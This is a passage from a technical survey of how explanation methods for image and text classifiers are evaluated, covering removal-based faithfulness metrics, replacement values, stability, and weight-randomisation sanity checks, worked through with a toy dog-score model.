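Examples also suggest hypotheses. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible energy sources for the Sun would have missed nuclear reactions, and no statistical test of the listed candidates would have helped. Olah and Jermyn think that research on neural networks is often in this position. They add that numbers can mislead. In their own work on splitting a network's activity into interpretable features, summary statistics made one technique look promising, and they realised they had been misled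 only when they looked at individual features. An example also shows readers what a method produces, which an average score can't do. Finally, a single example can refute a general claim. One confirmed case of a classifier relying on snow to identify a wolf disproves the claim that it always recognises wolves by the animal itself.

Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that the defence is much weaker for heatmaps, because the striking structure in a heatmap may come from the photograph rather than the network, in which case a further argument or experiment is needed. Hooke's example also doesn't support claims about how common something is. A drawing of cells in one piece of cork shows that cork has cells, but biologists had to examine many other tissues before they could say that organisms in general are made of them. In 1839 Theodor Schwann correctly proposed that cells are the units of living things,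 but he was badly wrong in proposing that they form somewhat as crystals do.

Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. For instance, they look at images that activate the neurons moderately as well as strongly, test the neurons on artificial curves at many angles, and rotate images to see whether the neuron for the next angle responds instead. They also build curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, and these largely reproduce the originals' behaviour. Although they concede that the neurons might still respond to something else on rare occasions, this is much stronger evidence than a page of the images that activate the neurons most, and it supports a claim about how these neurons generally behave.

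The same essay also says that thousands of hours of studying neurons have convinced its authors that the typical neuron, or in some cases a combination of neurons, is understandable. They may be right, and their experience deserves some trust. But this is a claim about how often neurons are understandable, which the essay's worked examples can't establish. Establishing it would require knowing how many neurons they examined, how they chose them and how many they failed to understand.

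## How is faithfulness to the model measured?

To find out how often an explanation method works, researchers need a test they can run on thousands of inputs without judging each explanation by eye. Most such tests of faithfulness remove the features that the explanation marks as important and measure how the model's output changes. If a heatmap for "dog" is brightest over the ears, covering the ears should lower the dog score more than covering a patch of lawn.

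The idea leaves several choices open. Researchers must decide how many features to remove at once, what to put in their place, and whether to test the size of the importance numbers or only their order. A toy model is enough to show that these choices can change which explanation wins. Suppose three parts of a photograph matter: the left ear (x1), the right ear (x2) and the collar (x3). Each has the value 1 when it is visible and 0 when someone has covered it. The model computes its dog score as

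s(x) = 3·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3

One visible ear adds 3 points to the score, a second ear adds nothing, and the collar adds 2. When both ears and the collar are visible, x = (1, 1, 1) and the score is 5.

### Removing a chosen set

The simplest test removes one set of features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark from seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They proposed two faithfulness metrics for explanations that pick out a set of words R:

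- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that s falls when the selected words are removed. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because a value of zero means that s is the same with the selected words alone as with the full text.

Now take two explanations of the dog score that each name a single feature:

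| Explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score from it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1}, the left ear | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| {x3}, the collar | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The collar has better comprehensiveness than the left ear but worse sufficiency. The left ear alone supports more of the score than the collar alone, but removing it doesn't lower the score because the right ear makes up for it. The two metrics still disagree with two features. The pair of ears has the best comprehensiveness (3), while one ear plus the collar has the best sufficiency (0).

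Neither metric is wrong here. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a highlighted set of features can be read as a claim that the output depends on them, or as a claim that they are enough to produce it. The left ear is a poor account of what the score depends on, but a fair account of what would be enough to produce most of it.

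Many explanation methods score every word without selecting any, so someone has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung's team offered two solutions. One takes as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in the dataset. The other repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results.

The resulting numbers mean little by themselves because they depend on the model and the task, so DeYoung and colleagues also ran the tests on random importance scores as a control. On a set of commonsense questions, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes at a certain step) reached a comprehensiveness of 0.080, only slightly above the 0.072 for random scores. LIME reached 0.223. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. On a fact-checking dataset,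 attention weights and random scores had the same sufficiency, 0.122.

A random control can also reveal that a test has little to measure. On reports of medical trials, where the model itself performed poorly, the comprehensiveness of every method lay between −0.002 and 0.046, and random scores got −0.001. (A negative value means that the model became more confident after losing the words.)

### Removing features in order

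An older procedure avoids the cut-off by removing features one after another. Researchers often call it pixel flipping. In the version of Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by the heatmap, most important first.
2. Replace the top region with random colours and record the category's score.
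3. Replace the next region as well, record the score again, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the drop in score over all the steps, including the untouched image at step 0, and then over all the images.

Written as a formula for one image, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements, the result is

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], with k running from 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A large value means that the model's score fell quickly, so the heatmap ranked influential regions first.

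Samek's team used regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the first 100, which covered 15.7% of the image. They repeated each run ten times to even out the random colours, and they used 5,040 images from each of three collections. They compared three kinds of heatmap with a random order of regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, without losing any of it, did best on all three collections. One of the team, Sebastian Bach, had led the work that introduced LRP. The gradient heatmaps of Simonyan and colleagues did much worse. On scenes from one collection, SUN397, they were worse than the random order at finding the regions the classifier was sensitive to.

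Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned the procedure into two metrics that are now the most popular in image research. For deletion, they remove pixels in order of importance and plot the category's probability against the fraction removed, so a small area under the curve is good. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the sharp pixels in order of importance, so a large area is good.

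The toy model has only three features, so the curves are easy to work out by hand. Deleting x1, then x2, then x3 gives the scores 5, 5, 2 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of (5+5)/2 + (5+2)/2 + (2+0)/2 = 9.5. The table also shows insertion, starting from a photograph with everything covered:

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
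|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 9.5 | 0, 3, 3, 5 | 8.5 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 8.5 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 9.5 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 10.5 | 0, 3, 5, 5 | 10.5 |

Of the first two orders, the one that starts with the collar does better on both metrics. The third order is the best possible for insertion and the worst possible for deletion, because inserting an ear and then the collar restores the full score as fast as possible, but deleting in that order leaves one ear visible until the end. Insertion rewards roughly the same thing as sufficiency, and deletion roughly the same thing as comprehensiveness.

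On ImageNet photographs, with a standard network called ResNet50, Petsiuk's team reported these averages for their own method, RISE, and two others:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |

The RISE paper doesn't include a random order for comparison, so it's hard to tell whether a gap of 0.014 in the deletion score is large. RISE makes its heatmaps by blacking out random parts of the image many times and recording the model's output. This is nearly the same operation as the deletion test, which may give RISE an advantage over methods that work differently.

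The shape of a heatmap also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) ran one explanation method on coarser and finer grids over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Finer grids produced sharper heatmaps and better deletion scores, while coarser grids produced more spread-out heatmaps and better insertion scores. A ranking by either metric therefore partly reflects how concentrated each method's heatmaps are. The paper's own method does best on deletion, but the paper has an independent reason for recommending deletion over insertion, because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts far from it.

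### Predicting the size of the change

Pixel flipping uses only the order of the importance numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. They treat a feature attribution as a set of predictions: if x1 has an importance of 1.5 and x3 has 2, then removing both should lower the score by 3.5. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

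infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) )² ]

In this formula, φ is the list of importance numbers, and I is the perturbation, the amount the tester subtracts from each feature. I·φ is the predicted drop, s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop, and E is the average over all the perturbations the tester chooses to include. A lower value means the explanation is more faithful.

Two possible attributions for the dog score are (1.5, 1.5, 2) and (0, 0, 2). The first splits the ears' 3 points equally between the two ears. The second gives each feature the amount by which removing that feature alone lowers the score.

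| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by (1.5, 1.5, 2) | Drop predicted by (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 together | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, (0, 0, 2) has an infidelity of 0 and (1.5, 1.5, 2) has (2.25 + 2.25 + 0)/3 = 1.5. If the tester removes both ears together, (1.5, 1.5, 2) has an infidelity of 0 and (0, 0, 2) has 9. If the tester mixes the two tests, (1.5, 1.5, 2) has the lower infidelity only when joint removal makes up more than one trial in seven.

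Both attributions come from existing methods. With 0 as the replacement value, SHAP gives (1.5, 1.5, 2) for this model, and occlusion, an old method that covers each feature in turn, gives (0, 0, 2). Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the method with the lowest infidelity depends on how the input is changed. Occlusion minimises infidelity for single-feature removals, the gradient for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and SHAP for random groups of features with a certain weighting. For one jump from the input to a fixed replacement image, infidelity is minimised by every method whose attributions add up to the total change in the model's output, including Integrated Gradients.

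They present this as a way to unify the methods, and it is a useful result. But it also means that a researcher who chooses the perturbations largely determines which method scores best. For photographs they suggest removing random squares, since the surrounding pixels reveal most of the information in a single missing pixel. They then derive the explanation that minimises infidelity under that choice. On images of handwritten digits it scored 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP and 2.38 for the gradient, as expected of a method designed to minimise this score.

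Yeh's team also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one classifier to rely only on the image and another to rely only on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from an explanation which half the classifier used. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, but only between 47% and 53% of the time, about chance, with three gradient-based methods that all had higher infidelity. This is encouraging evidence for the metric, but the team had set the perturbations to match the two halves of the picture exactly, and on an ordinary photograph nobody knows in advance which regions to remove together.

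Infidelity can also rank attributions differently from the metrics for selected sets. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model and three attributions for the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. This example does not establish how often such conflicts arise with real models or what could justify preferring one metric.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

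The main objection to all the metrics described so far is that an input with parts removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Ordinary photographs of dogs, for example, don't have squares of coloured noise scattered over them. If the model's score for "dog" falls, that may be because the squares cover evidence the model relied on, or because the picture is so unusual.

Suppose that every photograph used to train the toy model showed either both ears or neither, so that x1 always equalled x2. Training could then have produced a model that needs one ear, 3·max(x1, x2), one that needs both, 3·min(x1, x2), or one that averages them, 3·(x1 + x2)/2. All three give identical outputs on photographs of the kind they were trained on. But covering only the left ear lowers the output by 0 points with the maximum, 3 with the minimum and 1.5 with the average. The comprehensiveness of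 {x1} therefore depends entirely on how the model treats one-eared dogs, which training did not determine. Hase, Xie and Bansal objected to such tests in 2021 partly because a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can depend on accidents such as its random starting values, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

A model's output for an image of a one-eared dog is still a fact about the model. That fact is useful to an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails, but less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the network flagged a real, complete scan.

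The early papers already contain signs of the problem. Samek's team tested the same classifier on two image collections, MIT Places and SUN397, though it had been trained only on MIT Places. On MIT Places, the gradient heatmaps at first did clearly better than a random order, but on SUN397, whose images differ from the training data, they did worse than random. Samek and colleagues suggest that training had not properly shaped how the classifier's output varies on such images. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval patch of pixels on a plain grey canvas may lead the classifier to answer "balloon" confidently. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which raised the scores of all the methods.

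For deletion they did the opposite and painted the removed pixels a constant colour, because blurring a small region hardly lowered the score. A good classifier can fill in the blurred details from the surroundings. They said they wanted to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This makes the curve steep, but it is open to the objection that a method can fool a classifier by creating odd-looking images as well as by removing evidence. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, list this as the main way to get a good deletion score without a faithful explanation. They add that the metric can mislead when features are highly correlated, because the model can use a feature that is still visible, and a good explanation then gets a bad score, as happens with the ears.

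A random control removes only part of the difficulty. Random deletion also produces strange images, but they are strange in a different way. It scatters small holes over the whole picture, while deletion guided by a smooth heatmap cuts one large hole with a sharp edge. If the classifier is more sensitive to one kind of damage, the comparison will favour one side regardless of how good the explanation is.

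### Retraining the model or filling the gap

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced ROAR, or "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to address the network's unfamiliarity with altered images. They rank the pixels of every image by a given explanation method and replace the highest-ranked fraction in both the training and test images. They then train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because this network was trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy should mean that useful information has been removed.

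Many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered the retrained network's accuracy no more than removing pixels at random did. Only certain methods that combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image clearly beat the random ranking.

ROAR takes a lot of computing time. Testing ten methods at five levels of removal requires fifty training runs, before any repeats. A more serious problem is that ROAR tests a retrained network, while the heatmaps explain the original one. Suppose the original model used only the left ear, and a heatmap correctly highlighted it. After someone deletes the left ear from every photograph, a retrained network can learn to use the right ear and be just as accurate, so the faithful heatmap would look worthless. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that a network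 can't find elsewhere in the image. This is a property of the data, and it may differ from what the original model relied on. DeYoung's team kept the existing model for their own metrics and noted this as the difference from ROAR.

The shape of the removed region can also leak information. If a heatmap traces a bird precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn that such holes mean "bird". Accuracy then stays high, so the precise heatmap scores worse than a less precise one would. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region strongly affected results.

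Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), avoids retraining by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. The filled region blends into its surroundings, so its outline carries less information and the picture is closer to those the original network was trained on. ROAD made different versions of the removal test agree better and saved up to 99% of the computing time.

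This kind of imputation has a problem that Petsiuk's team had already found with blurring. Most of what was in a small hole can be inferred from the neighbouring pixels, so the test removes very little. Larger holes are filled with a smooth smear, which few training photographs contain.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill even a large hole with something that looks real, so the network only sees plausible photographs, but the method can still fail. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Back to the Baseline*, using the classifier that had learned to recognise animals by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow. When the tester removes the snow, the inpainting model uses the rest of the picture to fill the hole with more snow, so the score doesn't change and the faithful heatmap fails the test. If an unfaithful heatmap highlights the animal, the inpainting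 model may replace the animal with snow too. They also show two very different masks, one scattered at random and one structured, that lead to nearly the same reconstructed picture and so would get similar deletion scores.

The difficulty can arise with features other than snow, and even when the inpainting is perfect. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two meanings of an absent feature. A tester can replace the feature with a reference value regardless of the other features, or average over its likely values given the other features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent of each other. Inpainting approximates the second meaning. In the toy example, where every training photograph showed both ears or neither, a perfect inpainting model that saw the right ear would always paint the left ear back. Removing x1 would therefore not change the model's output, even if the model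 looked only at the left ear.

Better software won't remove the conflict between isolating what one feature contributes and keeping the input realistic. To isolate the contribution, the tester has to break the feature's usual links with the other features, which makes the input unlike the data the model was trained on. If the tester preserves those links, the other features still carry the removed information.

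### How much the replacement value matters

Most researchers avoid both retraining and inpainting and simply pick a replacement value, such as black or the average colour. Picard's team, whose manuscript dates from June 2024 and appeared publicly in December 2025, measured how much that choice affects the results. They applied more than 15 explanation methods to a ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and computed deletion scores with different replacement values. The eleven in the study fall into four groups:

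- a single colour: black, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset
- noise, drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution
- material from the image itself: its average colour, or its own pixels shuffled nearby or across the whole picture
- changes to the image's frequencies, which scramble either the strength or the position of its wave patterns

The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the replacement value. A paper that reports deletion with black pixels may therefore name a different best method from a paper that uses noise, even if both use the same network and photographs. The ranking was just as unreliable for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, in a test on 6,000 explanations with nine replacement values.

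Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings for the ResNet50, but only slightly more stable for the transformer, where they depended far more on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues think this stability is a misleading reason to prefer insertion. At each step they measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close. Insertion starts with a picture made entirely of replacement pixels, so it mostly rewards methods that quickly restore something the network recognises. That could produce similar rankings for every replacement value without showing which explanation is the most faithful. It also weakens the common advice, repeated by Gipiškis and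 Kurasova, to report the two metrics together, because insertion relies more on images far from the training data, which is the problem it is supposed to offset.

Another proposed solution is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Blücher and colleagues found in 2024 that this difference gave more consistent rankings. Picard's team tried it with ten replacement values and twelve explanation methods, and the rankings again depended on the replacement value. They suspect the earlier study used only mild replacements, which leave much of the information in place.

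They also argue mathematically that the instability does not depend on the complexity of deep networks. In a linear model with the score x1 + 3·x2 and the input (4, 1), setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 4 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3, so the best explanation ranks x1 first. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change is 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, whatever the input, so the best explanation ranks x2 first. When features are set to zero, the best order depends on each weight multiplied by its feature's value, which is what Integrated Gradients and occlusion compute here, whereas with added noise it depends only on the weights.

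The published proof then concludes that plain gradient heatmaps are optimal for deletion with noise, but that step appears to contain a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the score of any feature with a positive weight, so deleting features from the smallest weight to the largest gives the lowest deletion curve, the reverse of the gradient's order. The gradient's order would be right for these positive weights if the test measured the size of the change. The error doesn't affect the main point, that two common replacement values can require different feature rankings even in a model as simple as a weighted sum.

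Picard's team want a replacement value to remove the information in a region while keeping the picture close to the training data. None of the existing values they tested did both, and the ones that removed the most information produced the pictures least like the training data. Many of the values also weren't neutral. When the researchers gave pictures made only of replacement pixels to the ResNet50, it confidently assigned most of them to some category, so a network may treat a patch that looks blank to a person as evidence.

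They therefore propose computing a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser starts from the typical frequencies of natural photographs and adjusts the image until the values in the network's last internal layer before the output are as close to zero as possible. The tester takes the replacement pixels from this image. Because the same image is used for every photograph, it can't restore the snow. In their measurements, it gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data than the existing replacement values did.

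This is a sensible proposal, with some weaknesses. The optimiser may not find the best picture, as the team acknowledge. A picture that produces no activity as a whole may still produce some when a piece of it is placed inside a real photograph, with a visible seam around it. Because the replacement differs between networks, an explanation method's scores on different networks are harder to compare. Most importantly, the evidence for the new replacement is that it does well on the two properties its designers chose. They didn't show that tests using it rank faithful explanations above unfaithful ones, which would require models whose reasoning is known in advance.

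## Does the explanation change only when it should?

Removal tests must replace each removed feature with something, and the choice of replacement can decide which method scores best. Stability and randomisation tests avoid this problem by leaving every feature in place. To pass a stability test, an explanation should stay roughly the same when the input changes slightly, and to pass a randomisation test, it should change when randomisation destroys what the model has learned. A useless explanation can get a perfect score on either kind of test, so it makes sense to consider them together.

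### Nearly the same input, a different explanation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured stability around one input x at a time. They searched nearby inputs y for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all y within a distance ε of x

Φ(x) is the list of importance numbers for x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. L(x) is known as the local Lipschitz estimate. Yeh and colleagues, who also defined infidelity, left out the division and called the result max-sensitivity:

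max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖, over all y within a distance r of x

Lower values mean a more stable explanation in both cases.

The toy dog model shows how L(x) and max-sensitivity differ if its features can take any value between 0 and 1. Its score was three times the larger ear value plus twice the collar value. Suppose the left ear is at 1, the right ear at 0.98 and the collar at 1. Only the larger ear counts, so the gradient is (3, 0, 2). If the ears swap values, the score is still 5, but the gradient becomes (0, 3, 2). The input has moved by 0.028 and the explanation by 4.24, a ratio of 150. The ratio is highest just past the point where the ears are equal. That point is half as far away, so L(x) is 300 for a search radius of 0.1. If the ears had differed by only 0.002, L(x) would be 3,000, while max-sensitivity would still be 4.24. Yeh's team preferred max-sensitivity partly because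 it stays finite in such cases.

Researchers can only estimate either maximum by trying a limited number of nearby inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 tries per input for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A short search can find a value below the true maximum but not above it, so the published scores are if anything too favourable, probably most of all for LIME and SHAP.

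Even so, all seven methods they tested on handwritten digits gave noticeably different explanations after minor changes to the image. LIME was the worst affected. They also searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter the explanation. The original and altered pictures looked the same, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet the gradient heatmaps were very different. The search was too slow to repeat on many photographs, so this example can't show how common the problem is.

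Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, have better evidence on that, because they drew 512 photographs at random from those that the network classified correctly and reported results over all of them. Their attack works as follows:

1. Choose a goal, such as lowering the importance of the pixels that rank highest or moving the centre of the heatmap as far as possible.
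2. Nudge every pixel in the direction that serves this goal, but never further than a fixed limit from its original value.
3. Repeat this 300 times.
4. Of all the altered photographs that still get the original label, keep the one whose heatmap has changed most.

The attacks greatly changed the heatmaps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP), but hardly affected the network's confidence. In one example, they moved the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

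Random noise also changed the explanations. When Ghorbani's team shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. That figure overstates the visible change, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a typical ImageNet photograph and a highlight that moves to the neighbouring pixel counts as a loss. The overall shape of the heatmaps did not change much. The deliberate attacks are more worrying, since someone could use them to hide what a model relied on.

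### Is the method unstable, or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in a gradient heatmap to the network. They say the heatmap correctly measures the network's slope at each exact input, before and after the attack, but the slope differs between the two points. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by about H·δ, where H is the table of second derivatives, which record how quickly each slope changes. H is zero in a linear model, so the gradient never changes, but it is nonzero in a deep network, where small contributions from many thousands of pixels can add up. The input change that most affects the explanation also tends to point in a different direction from the one that most affects the prediction, which helps explain why the predicted label can stay the same.

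The dog model partly supports them. The gradient correctly switches from one ear to the other, because tiny changes to the smaller ear have no effect. But for the same model and the same two inputs, with 0 as the replacement value, SHAP gives (1.53, 1.47, 2) before the swap and (1.47, 1.53, 2) after it. That is a change of 0.085, a fiftieth of the gradient's change. The instability therefore comes from combining a model that has a sharp bend with a method that uses only one point. SHAP won't always be this stable, because on inputs with many features the software usually estimates it from a sample of feature combinations, which adds variation.

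*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar result for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient heatmaps of many noisy copies of the input. A SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where G is the steepest slope of the model and σ is the amount of noise. A steeper model weakens this guarantee, and more noise strengthens it.

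With enough noise the limit approaches zero, and the explanation hardly depends on the input at all. This is why a stability metric is not enough on its own. An explanation method that returns the same numbers for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible score, but gives the user no information about any particular decision. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own metric, and their results on ImageNet show why it matters. The method they designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04 against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others, but ranked last on max-sensitivity, with 1.33 against 0.41 to 1.16.

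Stability and faithfulness can also improve together. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Yeh's team prove that smoothing lowers both under certain conditions. They also prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model itself, its infidelity must be high for some nearby input. A stability score is therefore easier to interpret if researchers also report how much the model's output changed.

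The right amount of stability also depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that uses both the object and some background noise, where the noise matters only for some inputs. An engineer debugging the classifier wants to see the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the objects would rather have an explanation that leaves it out, even if that makes the explanation more stable than the model. This seems right, so no single target value for stability suits every use.

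Researchers now largely accept that heatmaps are fragile. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that people can produce arbitrary attributions while barely changing the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues include stability, which they call continuity, among the seven properties they want explanations to have, but they find that the field hasn't agreed on which metrics to use.

### Destroying what the model learned

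An explanation that never changes would be caught at once by a tester who swapped the model for a different one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues developed two tests from this idea. The first scrambles the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned:

1. Compute the heatmap of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
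3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. With Inception v3, a standard image classifier, this took 17 steps.
4. At each step, compare the new heatmap with the original, for example by the rank correlation of the pixels or by SSIM, a common measure of how similar two pictures look.

They also tried randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others intact, with similar results.

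In the second test, Adebayo's team shuffled the training labels of a dataset and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

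The weight test gave these results:

| Method | What happened to the heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed substantially | Passed |
| Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost no change | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous method's heatmap by Grad-CAM's | Almost no change | Failed |
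| Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input | Signs changed almost at once, but the object stayed visible | Depends on the measure |

The label test gave the same result as the earlier test for the gradient and Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop's heatmaps did change visibly, but still highlighted plausible parts of the digits even though the network had learned only random labels.

The methods in the last row multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its difference from a replacement value. If the background and the replacement value are both black, the background's importance is zero whatever the gradient, so a digit stays visible even when the gradients are random. But the signs of the importance values become random, so the rank correlation falls to about zero if the researcher keeps the signs and stays high if the researcher drops them. Yeh's team found the same pattern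 when they randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, in both plain and smoothed versions, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.18 with signs and 0.57 to 0.62 without. A researcher could therefore honestly report that Integrated Gradients passed or that it failed, depending on whether they kept the signs.

The failing methods were also the ones whose heatmaps looked most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo's team analysed a single-layer network to see how edges could appear without the network having learned anything. The network slides a small filter over the image, and each position of the filter is either active or inactive. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a flat area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the heatmap even if the filter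 is random. The team suggests that something similar may happen in deeper networks but doesn't prove it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. It is far from sufficient, because a program that printed new random numbers each time would pass, although it would fail a test of stability. A program could even pass both tests without explaining anything. Suppose it used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and returned the same noise for every photograph. Its output would be perfectly stable across inputs and would change completely when someone scrambled the weights.

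### When a good method fails

Researchers disagree more about whether a method that fails must be bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A network with random weights still responds to it, so heatmaps of the random and trained networks could both reasonably highlight the digit. The two heatmaps would then look alike even if the explanation method worked perfectly.

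They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of categories and ignore the other. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and Guided Backprop highlighted whichever of the two the network had to identify. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed by this standard.

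The argument is convincing, but its evidence is example heatmaps that readers judge by eye, with no average over the test set. The argument also doesn't help someone who uses Guided Backprop on ordinary photographs, where the heatmap may look the same whatever the network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reasonably concludes that a failure counts against a particular combination of method, network and task, and doesn't show that the method ignores the weights in general. Yona and Greenfeld add that if both methods pass once the task is chosen carefully, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

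In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with two tests that gave conflicting results. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the regions that each method ranked highest with blurred copies and recorded the drop in the network's output. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. When they scrambled the network's weights instead, Guided Backprop and LRP did worse. Most of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had some stake in the outcome, and they concede that removal tests are also imperfect. But they give two reasons to distrust the randomisation scores, and neither reason depends on which method anyone prefers.

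One reason is that the similarity measure favours noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps in the same small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Say both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor drops to 0.005, which looks like an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from being noisy.

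The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. By one of the team's theorems, if one group of signals is five times as strong as another of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 6% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder's team randomised one layer near the top of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 categories stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that barely changed was accurate.

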